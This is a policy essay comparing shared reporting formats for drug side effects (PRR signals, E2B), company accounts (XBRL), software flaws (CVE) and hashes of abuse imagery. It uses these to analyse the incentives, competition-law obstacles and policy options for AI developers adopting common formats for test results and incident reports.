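Evans, Waller and Davis proposed three conditions for a signal in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation from spontaneous adverse drug reaction reports* (2001): a PRR of at least 2, at least three cases, and a chi-squared statistic of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the table departs from what chance would produce. It is about 27 here, so the drug meets all three conditions and warrants investigation.

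If the 12 cases come equally from the six countries, each country has two cases among 100 reports on the drug. The ratio is still about 4 in every country, but none has the three cases needed for a signal, so the signal appears only when the countries' reports are pooled.

The common file format lets the recipient's software read the cases, but the software also needs the MedDRA dictionary to group cases of the same reaction. If each country used a different name for liver failure, the pooled file would have six reactions with two cases each, and a program that counted names would again find nothing.

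The calculation uses only reports and ignores how many people took the drug, so a ratio of 4 does not mean that the drug quadruples the risk of liver failure. Leaving out the number of users is an advantage when nobody knows it, but the ratio can rise because a television programme prompted patients to report. The method is also weak for common illnesses. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004 after a clinical trial, rather than pooled reports, established that it raised the risk of heart attacks, which are common in older patients anyway.

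Evans and colleagues tried the method on 15 newly marketed drugs in British data and found 481 signals. About 70% were known side effects, which shows that the method detects real reactions. Another 13% probably came from the patients' underlying diseases, and the remaining 17%, about 80 signals, needed further evaluation as possible new reactions. The study tested a calculation on one country's consistently coded reports, so it does not show how much the international format added.

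Most side effects never enter the system. Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies in *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2006) and found that a median of 94% went unreported. At that rate, the 12 reports in the example would represent about 200 cases. The ratio would stay the same if doctors under-reported every drug and reaction equally, but the signal would appear much later than it would with full reporting.

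Drug companies had to comply because regulators already required them to report serious reactions. The EU made electronic reporting compulsory in 2005, eight years after ICH agreed on the E2B format, and the United States did so in 2015. Changing versions was also slow. ICH completed a third version of E2B in the early 2010s, but Europe did not require it until 2022, and the US regulator did not accept it for drugs already on sale until 2024. During the overlap, a company selling drugs in both places could need two versions of the same report, and ICH had to publish rules for converting one into the other.

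### Company accounts in XBRL

Charles Hoffman, an American accountant, began work in 1998 on what became XBRL, a format that attaches a machine-readable tag to each number in a company's accounts. A tag such as `Revenues` comes with a currency, a period and a definition from a shared dictionary. Software can then collect revenue figures from a thousand companies without anyone copying them by hand.

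The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, first invited companies to file in XBRL in 2005, but only about a hundred took part. The SEC made XBRL compulsory for roughly the 500 largest companies in 2009, for other large companies in 2010, and for nearly all the rest in 2011. Few common formats allow such a clear comparison of voluntary and compulsory filing, since the format was almost the same before and after the rule.

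However, the SEC let companies create their own tags for items that the dictionary did not cover. Suppose one airline reports baggage fees under a standard tag for revenue from services, and another invents `CheckedBagIncome`. An investor's software will find the first airline's fees and show a blank for the second, although both airlines filed valid reports. In *Flex or Break? Extensions in XBRL Disclosures to the SEC* (2011), Debreceny, Farewell and colleagues found that about 40% of the company-specific tags in early filings were unnecessary because the dictionary already had an equivalent.

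The EU has since tried to limit this problem. A listed company in Europe that creates a tag for its main financial statements generally has to link it to the closest broader item in the standard dictionary. Software that does not recognise `CheckedBagIncome` can then at least count it as revenue. Designers of AI formats could require similar links for new fields in schemas such as Every Eval Ever, whose extension slots currently let contributors name fields as they like.

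In 2005, American bank regulators moved the quarterly reports of some 8,000 banks to XBRL, using a fixed form to which banks could not add their own tags. Their white paper, *Improved Business Process Through XBRL* (2006), reported that the share of reports arriving without errors rose from 66% to 95%, and that each analyst could handle 550 to 600 banks instead of 450 to 500. These are among the largest measured gains from any common format, but part of the improvement probably came from the new system's requirement that banks check their figures and explain oddities before submitting.

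Studies of investors have less consistent results. Blankespoor, Miller and White, in *Initial Evidence on the Market Impact of the XBRL Mandate* (2014), compared the first companies to adopt XBRL with other companies. Around the adopters' annual reports, the gap between buying and selling prices widened and trading fell, the opposite of what the SEC had hoped. One possible reason is that large investors had the software to use the tagged data and small investors did not, so traders grew more wary of dealing with someone better informed. Kim, Lim and No, in *The Effect of First Wave Mandatory XBRL Reporting across the Financial Information Environment* (2012), found that share prices were less volatile around the filings and concluded that investors were better informed.

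Later work is more favourable to the mandate. In *Leveling the Playing Field between Large and Small Institutions* (2018), Bhattacharya, Cho and Kim found that small investment institutions became more responsive to annual reports relative to large ones. If this result and the one from Blankespoor and colleagues are both right, the benefit may have needed several years and cheaper software to reach smaller investors. An evaluation of a new AI format after one year could easily miss such a benefit or show a temporary loss.

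Blankespoor also found that companies put more numbers in the notes to their accounts once they had to tag those notes in detail (*The Impact of Information Processing Costs on Firm Disclosure Choice*, 2019). A format can therefore lead companies to disclose more information, as well as make that information easier to read.

Small companies complained about the expense. In surveys by the American Institute of CPAs and the industry group XBRL US, the average yearly cost for small listed companies fell from about $10,000 in 2014 to about $5,500 in 2017. The companies paid this themselves, while most of the benefit went to people who read the accounts.

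### Fingerprints of banned images

These fingerprints are hashes, like the code that ties a C2PA manifest to its picture. An ordinary hash changes completely if a single pixel changes. Platforms that look for known images of child sexual abuse therefore also use perceptual hashes, which stay similar when someone shrinks or compresses a picture. Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid developed the best-known perceptual hash, PhotoDNA, in 2009.

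The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US non-profit, distributes lists of hashes of known child sexual abuse images to platforms. A platform hashes each upload and checks the list for a close match. Companies can therefore recognise an image without exchanging copies of it, which would usually be illegal. US law requires platforms to report such material when they learn of it but does not require them to search for it, so hash matching is largely voluntary there.

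The method works because people share the same files again and again. Facebook analysed the child-exploitation content it reported in October and November 2020 and found that more than 90% was identical or similar to content it had reported before. Copies of six videos made up more than half of what it reported in those months. Another platform with the hashes of those six videos could catch a large amount of material with very little new investigation. Facebook's figures show how much hashes can catch, but they do not isolate the gain from sharing hashes between companies.

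Platforms use different kinds of hash. In 2019, Facebook released a 256-bit perceptual hash called PDQ. Under its guidance, two pictures match if their hashes differ in no more than 31 bits, while unrelated pictures typically differ in about 128. PhotoDNA measures pictures differently and produces a different kind of hash. A platform that uses only PDQ cannot compare its uploads with a PhotoDNA list, and the hashes cannot be converted because neither contains enough information to calculate the other.

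Anyone who has the original image can calculate both types of hash, but the law lets very few organisations keep images of child abuse. NCMEC is one of them, so it can add a new type of hash to old entries, which a platform cannot do if it has deleted the image and kept only its hash. AI developers would have a similar but less serious problem if they exchanged labels for harmful prompts and deleted the text.

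Countries also classify the images differently. British investigators use three categories based on the severity of the abuse, while the American industry's four categories combine the child's apparent stage of puberty with the type of image. Some material, such as certain drawings, is illegal in one country but may be legal in another. Interpol therefore keeps a "baseline" category for severe images of real, young children that would be illegal almost anywhere. A platform can block that category worldwide without having to decide how to classify the harder cases.

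There is no such consensus on terrorist content. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced a shared database of hashes for this content in December 2016, which the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) now runs. At first, inclusion relied heavily on the United Nations' list of sanctioned groups, which has many Islamist organisations but few far-right ones. GIFCT later widened the rules to cover, for example, attackers' manifestos. Each member still decides what to do about a match, since a news outlet and a propaganda account may post the same clip.

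The 2019 attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, tested the arrangement. People kept editing the attacker's video to get it past the filters, and Facebook shared hashes of more than 800 visibly different versions with the other companies. Facebook said it removed 1.5 million copies from its site in the first 24 hours and blocked 1.2 million of those during upload. About 300,000 copies therefore got onto the site before Facebook removed them.

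A wrong entry spreads to every platform that relies on the shared hash list, and outsiders cannot inspect the images to find mistakes. NCMEC commissioned an outside audit of its list, which found that 99.99% of the files examined were correctly listed. Such an audit is harder for terrorist content because reviewers may disagree about whether a video praises an attack or documents it.

### Voluntary and compulsory adoption

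| Scheme | What is common | Who pays or compels | Time to adoption | Measured gain | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE | A number for each flaw | US government pays for the central work; use is mostly voluntary | 8 months from proposal to launch | No good estimate | Backlog; dependence on one funder |
| E2B and MedDRA | Report fields and medical terms | Regulators compel; companies pay | 8 years to the EU's duty, 18 to the American one | 481 signals for 15 drugs, in a British test | Most side effects go unreported |
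| XBRL | Tags for items in accounts | Regulators compel; companies pay | 11 years to the first SEC duty, 13 to nearly all companies | Error-free bank reports up from 66% to 95% | Company-specific tags |
| Hash sharing | Fingerprints of known files | Platforms and donors pay; matching is mostly voluntary | Platforms joined over several years from 2009 | Large potential from repeated files | Different hash types and inclusion rules |

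The voluntary schemes started sooner, but they required much less. A company can add a CVE number to its database or check uploads against a list without changing its other records, whereas drug makers and listed companies had to rebuild their reporting around dozens of fields. The times in the table therefore do not show that voluntary adoption is faster for the same kind of format. XBRL, which had both a voluntary and a mandatory phase, gained about a hundred filers in four years of voluntary filing and thousands in two years once filing was mandatory.

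How much of the data from mandatory filings readers can combine depends on the design of the form. The SEC obtained tagged accounts from nearly every listed company, but they were hard to compare because companies had created many of the early tags themselves. Bank regulators got more comparable data by using a form that did not let banks add their own items. This was possible because banks already reported the same items every quarter.

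The two approaches also fail in different ways. CVE almost stopped because one government contract was about to lapse. A budget cut at the SEC would not remove companies' duty to tag their accounts, though it could leave nobody to check them. Compulsory schemes are harder to correct, as the decade-long change to the third version of E2B shows.

Four schemes are too few to support a general rule, and all of them survived. Formats that companies abandoned left fewer records, so this selection probably makes common formats look more successful than they usually are.

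### Where the comparisons with AI fail

CVE could begin with a simple list because security companies already roughly agreed on what counted as one flaw. Mann and Christey observed that most scanning tools described flaws at a similar level of detail, more specific than "buffer overflow" and more general than a fault in one version of one program. AI developers have no such agreement. If a role-playing prompt gets past a chatbot's safeguards and a hundred rewordings also work, a database could reasonably give it one number or a hundred. It is also unclear whether a flaw counts as fixed when one wording stops working. Someone has to decide what gets a number before forms for AI flaws can use a common numbering system.

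A drug's active ingredient stays the same for decades, so reports from different years describe the same product. Developers replace AI models within months and may change their safeguards without changing the name. Twelve cases over three years could involve six versions of a chatbot, with two cases for each version. A patient can read a drug's name on the box, while someone using an app may not know which company's model it uses.

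There are also too few reports. The PRR method needs three cases for a single product, but Mengesha and colleagues' search for self-harm cases in the OECD monitor yielded only three US cases from 2025 across all chatbots. Databases built from news stories would have to grow enormously, or take reports directly from users, before the method could work for any but the most common harms.

Labeling financial figures with XBRL was easier than creating a common format for AI test results, because the meaning of the figures was mostly settled. Accountants had spent decades agreeing on how to calculate revenue, auditors checked the totals, and everyone reported in units of money. AI testers still disagree about how to score a multiple-choice exam, as LLaMA 65B's two MMLU results showed.

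Hash lists recognise only material that people have already seen. They suit a video with thousands of copies, but a generator can produce a new abusive image every time, which won't match anything on the list. Jailbreaks have a similar problem, since attackers can completely reword a prompt without losing its effect. Developers could compare prompts by meaning instead, but each uses its own models to do so, and their measures of similarity, like PhotoDNA and PDQ hashes, are not interchangeable.

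There are also far fewer leading AI developers than firms in these schemes. CVE has more than 460 numbering authorities and the SEC has thousands of filers, while six companies signed the White House accord. Six companies form only 15 pairs, so they could exchange some records through direct agreements and a few converters. Regulators could also impose a format on them much faster than on every listed company. But each developer's absence matters more. If one of six equally large developers stayed out, a sixth of the records would be missing, and the others might never learn of a flaw found only in its models.

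## Incentives for and against common formats

The six leading developers could agree on common formats much faster than thousands of listed companies could, but only if each of them wants to. A common format becomes more useful as more developers adopt it, which economists call a network effect. The first developer to adopt one can't use it to read anyone else's records until another developer adopts it too.

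Network effects can make every company wait for the others to switch first. In *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation*, Farrell and Saloner (1985) found that an industry with incomplete information can get stuck with a poor standard when a better one exists, but that this cannot happen if the firms have identical preferences and complete information. Early adopters also bear a disproportionate share of the costs of temporary incompatibility when an industry changes standards gradually, according to Farrell and Saloner (1986) in *Installed Base and Compatibility*.

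Developers may also compete to have their own format adopted. Suppose two developers use different formats for test results. Each would gain 4 from sharing a format, but the one that switched would lose 1 by switching, leaving it with 3. Both would rather share a format than keep separate ones, but each may hold out in the hope that the other will switch.

Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, found that firms with good reputations or large networks tend to oppose compatibility, even when it would benefit society, because they would lose customers to smaller rivals. Any firm can block a standard that needs everyone's consent, but a single firm can build an adapter, such as a converter between two formats.

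Their model concerns products that buyers value more when other people use compatible ones, but few people would choose a chatbot because its system card has the same fields as a competitor's. Most of the benefit of comparable safety records goes to regulators, researchers and the public, so AI developers may have even less reason to adopt a common format than the firms in the model do.

### A payoff example

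Suppose five leading developers already publish their test results in a common format and a sixth is deciding whether to join. The figures are invented and could represent millions of dollars a year.

- The developer gains 4, because it can send one report to several regulators and use its competitors' results without converting them.
- It pays 1 to change its software and check the new records.
- It loses 5 because its results become easy to compare with better ones. Of this, 3 comes from customers who leave and 2 from lawsuits that use the comparison as evidence.

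Joining is worth 4 − 1 − 5 = −2 and staying out is worth 0, so the developer stays out. If a regulator imposes a penalty of 3 for staying out, that option is worth −3, so the developer joins. The developer is still worse off than it was without the rule, so it has a reason to lobby against the rule. The rule benefits society if other people gain more than the developer loses.

The outcome also depends on how many other developers have joined. Suppose each other adopter increases a developer's gain by 0.8 and, if that developer has poor results, increases its loss from comparison by 1.

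| Other developers that have joined | Value of joining with good results | Value of joining with poor results |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 1 | −0.2 | −1.2 |
| 2 | 0.6 | −1.4 |
| 5 | 3 | −2 |

A developer with good results would lose by adopting a common format first but gain if everyone adopted it, while one with poor results would lose however many others joined. A firm joint commitment could therefore be enough to persuade the first developer but not the second. Until a developer adopts the format, outsiders cannot tell from its non-adoption which kind it is.

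### Comparison, secrecy and liability

Developers are unlikely to say that they fear comparison, so the evidence has to come from what they do. The Evaluation Cards audit found empty fields for basic test settings in developers' own reports. OpenAI, however, was willing to add Google's SynthID watermark to its images. This difference is consistent with a fear of comparison, since a watermark doesn't rank the company using it as a test result does, but the EU's marking rules also gave companies a reason to adopt watermarks.

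Safety records can also reveal technical progress. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026) models a laboratory that discovers a real hazard in its technology. A public warning helps others defend themselves, but rivals also learn from it that the technology works, and they may speed up their own research. Laboratories with a valuable lead have the most to lose, so they withhold true findings more often. Rivals know this and infer less progress from published warnings.

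This theoretical result concerns whether companies report, whatever the format. But a common format could add to the problem if it required companies to report the tools and methods that brought out a dangerous ability. Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) favoured sharing general insights widely and restricting detailed scenarios and parameters to trusted technical bodies. A format could support this with a public part and a restricted part.

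Fear of lawsuits can lead companies to hide their findings. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes evidence from cyber insurance that insurers and their customers sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers after an incident, because a thorough investigation can create evidence of negligence. An insurer wants comparable records of past losses when it sets prices, but after an accident it may prefer that its customer write down as little as possible.

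A common format makes existing damaging facts easier to find. If an incident form has a field for the date the company first learned of a problem, a plaintiff's lawyer could compare that date with the repair date across hundreds of reports in minutes.

### Competition law

Developers often cite competition law as an obstacle to working together. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) recounts that Anthropic asked regulators in 2024 for guidance on which kinds of safety cooperation the law allows. Felstead includes standard-setting as a form of safety cooperation and argues that the mere possibility of legal action can deter companies, even if their fears are unfounded.

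In late 2024, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department, which enforce US competition law, withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors. The FTC told businesses to consult the statutes and court decisions instead. In February 2026, the two agencies opened an inquiry into possible new guidance.

The best evidence of a real legal obstacle concerns distillation, in which one company trains its model on the output of another's. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) quotes testimony from Chris Meserole, the Frontier Model Forum's executive director, that members had been cautious about even discussing how to identify distillation and had not discussed how to counter it. Distillation erodes the members' technical lead, so they have a strong commercial reason to cooperate against it. Their reluctance therefore suggests that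 legal fears matter, although Meserole speaks for companies that want more legal protection.

Developers also risk being sued. In September 2026, a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

An agreement to slow development is very different from an agreement on the fields in a test report. AI companies have asked for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, and Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports the administration's hostile response. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. These critics object to limits on competition, which a file format does not impose.

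Companies probably already have enough legal room to agree on formats. Most of the competition experts surveyed in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an antitrust exemption but saw value in official guidance. One suggested that a standards organisation could deal with safety concerns under current law. Companies can also ask the Justice Department to review a plan in advance. According to Just Security's article, a reply often takes months, which is too slow for an urgent threat, but the delay matters less for a standard, which takes years to write.

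### Inability and unwillingness

If a developer could share a record on its own but doesn't, this suggests that it is unwilling rather than unable. A developer can publish the temperature setting used in its tests, or convert its results to the Every Eval Ever schema, without speaking to a competitor, so competition law does not explain why it hasn't done so. It may have other reasons, such as secrecy, or may consider the work unimportant.

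In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran a joint safety evaluation that covered only publicly released models. The International Center for Law & Economics cites an analysis suggesting that competition law may discourage companies from including unreleased ones. However, neither company would want to show a rival an unfinished product, which could also explain why they left out unreleased models.

Developers' failure to share flaw reports also has more than one possible explanation. Longpre and colleagues attribute it to competitive incentives, but they observed only that developers don't share the reports, not why. The Forum's agreement gives its six members a channel for warning one another, but Meserole's testimony suggests that competition law still makes them cautious. Even if the members published how often they use the channel, a low number could reflect either legal fears or rivalry.

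Engineering cost is a weak excuse for the largest developers, since language models can extract documentation for 50 models for less than $3. Legal costs may matter more to small companies. The venture capital firm a16z (2026) argues that unclear rules can lead start-ups to abandon useful cooperation because even a lawful project can attract an expensive investigation.

Even a format that takes little work to adopt may not benefit a developer enough to justify the effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that many harms from AI fall on third parties, which weakens companies' incentives to reduce them. Similarly, if a developer spends a week making its test logs readable, this will mostly save time for outside researchers and regulators.

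### Reasons to adopt a common format

Less work on reports to regulators could be one of the clearest gains from a common format. A developer that has to report the same event in the EU, California and New York could use a single form, if all three governments accepted it. But Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft bill in the US House that would override state AI laws for three years. If the override covered state reporting duties, developers would have fewer reports to write and less to gain from a common form.

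Customers and hosting sites can also require a format. Croissant spread partly because a leading conference required it and hosting sites generated the files automatically. The developers of the most capable models usually sell access through their own services and large cloud companies, so an open repository has little power over them. A cloud company could require standard records for every model it sells, although Google, Microsoft and Amazon would then also be setting rules for their own models.

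Supporting common standards also improves a company's reputation. In a press release from Senator Jim Banks's office, *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), a Google executive praised a bill that would help the industry collaborate on "much-needed standard and benchmarks". Praising a bill takes little effort, so it is weaker evidence of willingness than a published record.

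Developers seem most willing to cooperate when they face the same attackers. Meserole testified that US models once led foreign ones by 12 to 18 months and that distillation had helped cut the lead to 4 to 6 months. In September 2026, OpenAI's policy chief said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). ProMarket reports plans for a centre where AI companies could share information about security threats.

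Shared defence also gives companies a practical reason to use the same format. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, suggests that developers could compare suspicious accounts, network origins and hashed prompts to detect distillation. As with the hash lists of banned images, they would find matches only if they used the same method. Adopting a shared method helps a company protect its own models without having to reveal their safety test scores.

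### What each policy changes

Different policies can change different numbers in the payoff example. The table uses the earlier case of a developer with poor results and five competitors that have already joined. The effect sizes are again invented.

| Policy | What changes | Value of joining | Value of staying out | Does it join? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | −2 | 0 | No |
| Legal mandate | Penalty of 3 for staying out | −2 | −3 | Yes |
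| Public purchasing | Contracts worth 3 for those that join | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Funding of maintainers | Switching cost falls from 1 to 0 | −1 | 0 | No |
| Safe harbour from lawsuits | Loss falls from 5 to 3 | 0 | 0 | Indifferent |
| Publicity for gaps | Staying out costs 1 in reputation | −2 | −1 | No |
| Funding and safe harbour | Switching cost and loss both fall | 1 | 0 | Yes |

A mandate works only if companies expect regulators to enforce it. If a company has a 10% chance of being fined 30, the expected penalty is 3. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) describes a June 2026 US bill that would require developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities. A Senate bill introduced in July would instead create a voluntary system for reporting AI incidents, according to Tech Policy Press's *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).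 A voluntary system has no penalty for not reporting, so companies would need another reason to take part.

The mandates for company accounts and drug reports also specified a format. A mandate that let AI developers report in any format could just produce more prose that software can't compare.

Requiring a common format in government contracts would affect only developers that want those contracts. It may be quicker than passing a new law, because an agency can often add the requirement to its next contract. The agency would have to specify the fields it needs, or bidders could meet the requirement with a long PDF.

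Funding the maintainers of a common format helps developers that are waiting for others to adopt it more than developers that are refusing to adopt it. If switching is free, a developer with good results no longer loses by adopting the format first, and it gains as soon as one other developer joins. A developer with poor results still declines. Maintainers also need money to keep a format working after developers adopt it, as the CVE programme's near-shutdown showed.

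Developers may need two kinds of safe harbour. The first protects companies from competition law when they cooperate, and the second protects them from some claims for damages when they report problems. *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025), a proposal for India, combines the second kind with a duty to report high-risk incidents. This protection should probably only prevent the report from being used as evidence. If it also covered liability for the harm itself, a company could escape responsibility for an accident by reporting it.

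The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a US Senate bill, would exempt companies from competition law when they exchange information about certain serious risks, including biological weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure and loss of control over AI. A company would have to prove that it acted in good faith and only to address those risks. It could not exchange information about prices or costs.

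The bill would help a developer warn a competitor about a chemical-weapons jailbreak, but probably not about a chatbot that recommends the wrong dose of heart medicine. It would not affect other lawsuits, including claims by people the models had harmed. Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode AI argues in the senators' press release that companies would "lose the excuse for staying silent". If the bill passed and developers still did not share information about the risks it covers, unwillingness would be a much more likely explanation.

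Guidance from regulators would be faster than a law but weaker. In 2014, the FTC and the Justice Department said that competition law should not block legitimate sharing of cyber threat information. Just Security's article explains that Congress passed an exemption the following year because their statement did not settle the uncertainty. Such a statement does not bind private plaintiffs or protect companies from state-law claims.

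Publicity takes few resources and can target specific gaps. Most social platforms labelled more AI-generated content in Indicator's second audit than in its first, but the EU's marking rules were also approaching, so publicity may not have been the cause. If customers assumed the worst about every empty field, leaving one blank could hurt a developer more than reporting a poor result. Few customers read test records closely enough for that, so publicity has a value of only 1 in the example.

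Governments could also pay developers for reports, but *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* warns that larger rewards bring both more reports and more pursuit by rivals. It proposes adding a confidential channel with the same rewards as the public one, so that the most advanced laboratories can report without alerting competitors. In the payoff example, such a channel could remove the loss of 3 from departing customers, but the public could no longer compare the results.

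### Whether voluntary coordination is enough

Part of the case for leaving formats to the companies is that there are few of them. The economists Liebowitz and Margolis argue that ownership and contracts can resolve many network effects without government help. In the example, the sixth developer loses 2 by joining, but its records are worth 0.8 to each of the five others, or 4 in total. If each of the five paid it 0.5, all six would be better off.

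*Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) lists four ways for companies to coordinate: independent adoption, negotiation in a standards body, following a leader, and converters. OpenAI followed a leader when it adopted Google's SynthID. Every Eval Ever uses converters, which could be written without every developer's consent.

Katz and Shapiro showed that firms may reject a socially useful standard even if they can pay one another, because they ignore the benefit to consumers. Suppose a format costs the industry 5, raises its combined profits by 3 before that cost, and benefits the public by 4. The total benefit of 7 exceeds the cost, but the companies would lose 2 and therefore decline. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also finds limited evidence that developers' voluntary safety measures work over the long term.

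Voluntary coordination seems most promising for provenance marks and warnings about shared attackers, because developers benefit directly and have little to fear from comparison. It is less likely to produce comparable test results and incident reports, because the companies that would look worst have the most reason not to take part. A legal duty or a condition in public contracts would probably work better for those records than another voluntary effort.

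An agreement among only the largest developers could also harm the others. Katz and Shapiro found that firms may have too strong an incentive to standardise when only some of an industry joins, because they ignore the losses of everyone else. One of the Chamber's experts warned that industries have a long history of using safety to justify anticompetitive standards. If a regulator adopted a format designed by the six leading developers, it would need to publish the specification and give smaller companies a say in later changes.
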